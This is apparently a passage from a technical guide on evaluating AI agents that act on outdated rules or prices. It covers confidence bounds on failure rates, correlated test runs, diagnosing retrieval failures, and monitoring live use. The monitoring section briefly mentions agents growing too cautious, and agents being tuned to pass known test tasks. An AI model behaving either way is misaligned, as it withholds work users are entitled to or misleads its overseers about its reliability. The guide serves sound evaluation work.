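Real documents often contain clues that information has changed, such as an "archived" heading or an email announcing an update. The tester should therefore run the same tasks again with clues like those in the company's own files, and report the results separately. These results are probably a better guide to ordinary work, while the results without clues show what happens when a label is missing. The difference between them shows how much the agent depends on staff remembering to label old documents.

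Realistic clues that information has changed may help agents less than expected. When Xu and colleagues added a version number to every tool description and a dated notice that the service had been updated, success rose only from 46% to 50%.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

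(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. After only 10 runs without a failure, the limit is 26%, so Opus 5 could still have a substantial failure rate on the insurance task despite its perfect score.

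The stale-action rate needs 300 changed cases, not 300 cases in total. The needless-check rate needs its own 300 unchanged cases.

These limits also assume that the runs are independent. If all 300 runs use the change from 14 to 30 days, they aren't independent, because they share the same documents, wording and way of finding the answer. An agent that handles this change well may pass all 300 and then fail on the first change to a delivery charge.

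Repeated runs of the same task can have strongly correlated outcomes. On BizAgentBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3% of its runs and passed all three attempts on 40% of the tasks. If each run had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed all three on about 23% (0.613³). The actual figure was higher because the model could do some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly at all.

Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough correction:

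effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per change − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how similar two runs of the same change are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 300 runs split evenly across ten changes are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and a perfect result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. If all 300 runs use one change, they are equivalent to about two independent runs. The tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect result, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from earlier tests that included failures.

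Writing many different changes is therefore better than repeating a few. When calculating uncertainty, the tester should treat all runs of one change as a group. Xu and colleagues similarly resampled whole tasks, keeping all the models' results for each task together.

Comparing versions of the same task takes fewer runs than proving that failures are rare. In the clinic test, 13 of the 16 tasks succeeded with the current value on display and failed with only the reminder. No task did the reverse. If the display made no difference, the chance of all 13 tasks favoring the same version would be about 1 in 4,000, the same as 13 coin tosses all landing on the same side.

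### Finding where a failure happened

An agent can act on the old version for four reasons, each with a different remedy. To tell them apart, the tester needs a log of when each version became available, what text the model received and when the agent committed to its action. The tester then works down this table and stops at the first row that fits.

| What the log shows | Cause | Likely remedy |
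|---|---|---|
| None of the agent's tools could have returned the new version in time | New information unavailable | Repair the data feed or publish the change sooner |
| The agent read the right source, which changed afterwards | Changed after the last check | Check closer to the commitment, or have the receiving system enforce the condition |
| The source had the new version, but the model never received it | Not retrieved | Require a re-check in code, or improve the search |
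| The model received the new version and used the old one | Retrieved but ignored | Remove the old copy, or have code compare the values |

The second row needs some judgement. If the workflow required the agent to read the information again during the gap and the agent didn't, the cause is the skipped check.

Kadu and colleagues log the server sending a page and the model receiving it as separate events, because a fault in the surrounding software can lose the page in between. Neither record shows that the model understood the page.

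The tester can confirm the diagnosis by putting the new version directly into the agent's prompt and running the task again. If the agent now succeeds, the problem was probably retrieval. In the clinic task, showing Opus 5 the current location raised its successes from 2 to 15, so most of those failures came from not looking it up. In Nakayashiki's experiments, redirecting one of the agent's checks had a similar effect. But when Sierra supplied the exact documents for the banking tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose only from 25% to 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the problem.

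Xu and colleagues had the service return the stored record after every change, so agents could see whether their request had worked. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a record showing the mistake but didn't correct it.

### From the test to live use

A test with equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases doesn't show how many live actions will go wrong. For that, the company also needs to know how often the agent will meet a change:

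share of live actions that go wrong = share that involve a change × stale-action rate

If an agent acts on the old fare in 10% of test cases where the fare has changed, and 3% of live bookings involve a changed fare, about 3 live bookings in 1,000 will go wrong. This holds only if live changes are about as hard to notice as those in the test, and small differences in conditions can have a large effect. Sierra found that three voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but only 26% to 38% with background noise and interruptions. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how well tests with changed rules or prices predict live errors.

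A test's expected answers can also be wrong. Sierra corrected some in the older τ-bench tasks after outside audits. A company's policy staff should therefore review the expected final records before anyone uses them to judge an agent.

A trial on live cases reduces some of this uncertainty. For a few weeks, the agent can propose each refund or filing while staff continue to decide. This costs little extra, but it tests the agent's response to a changed rule only if a rule changes during the trial.

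After release, the company should monitor four things:

- **Mismatches.** A separate program looks up which version was in force at each commitment and compares it with the one the agent used. It has to read the authoritative source, because the agent's own copy could hide the error.
- **Delay.** For each change, the company records how long the agent took to apply the new version for the first time.
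- **Interruptions.** A rise in re-checks, questions and cases passed to staff can mean that the agent has become too cautious, or that a source has become unreliable.
- **A random sample of completed cases.** A person reviews these, including cases decided in the customer's favour, because those customers rarely complain.

The company should also rerun the test whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or search system. It should turn each live failure into a new task with all five versions, and hide some tasks from the developers so they can't tune the agent to pass them.

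The live stale-action rate should count only actions that involved a change. If the shop's returns policy stayed the same all month, a thousand correct refunds don't show whether the agent would have noticed a new policy.
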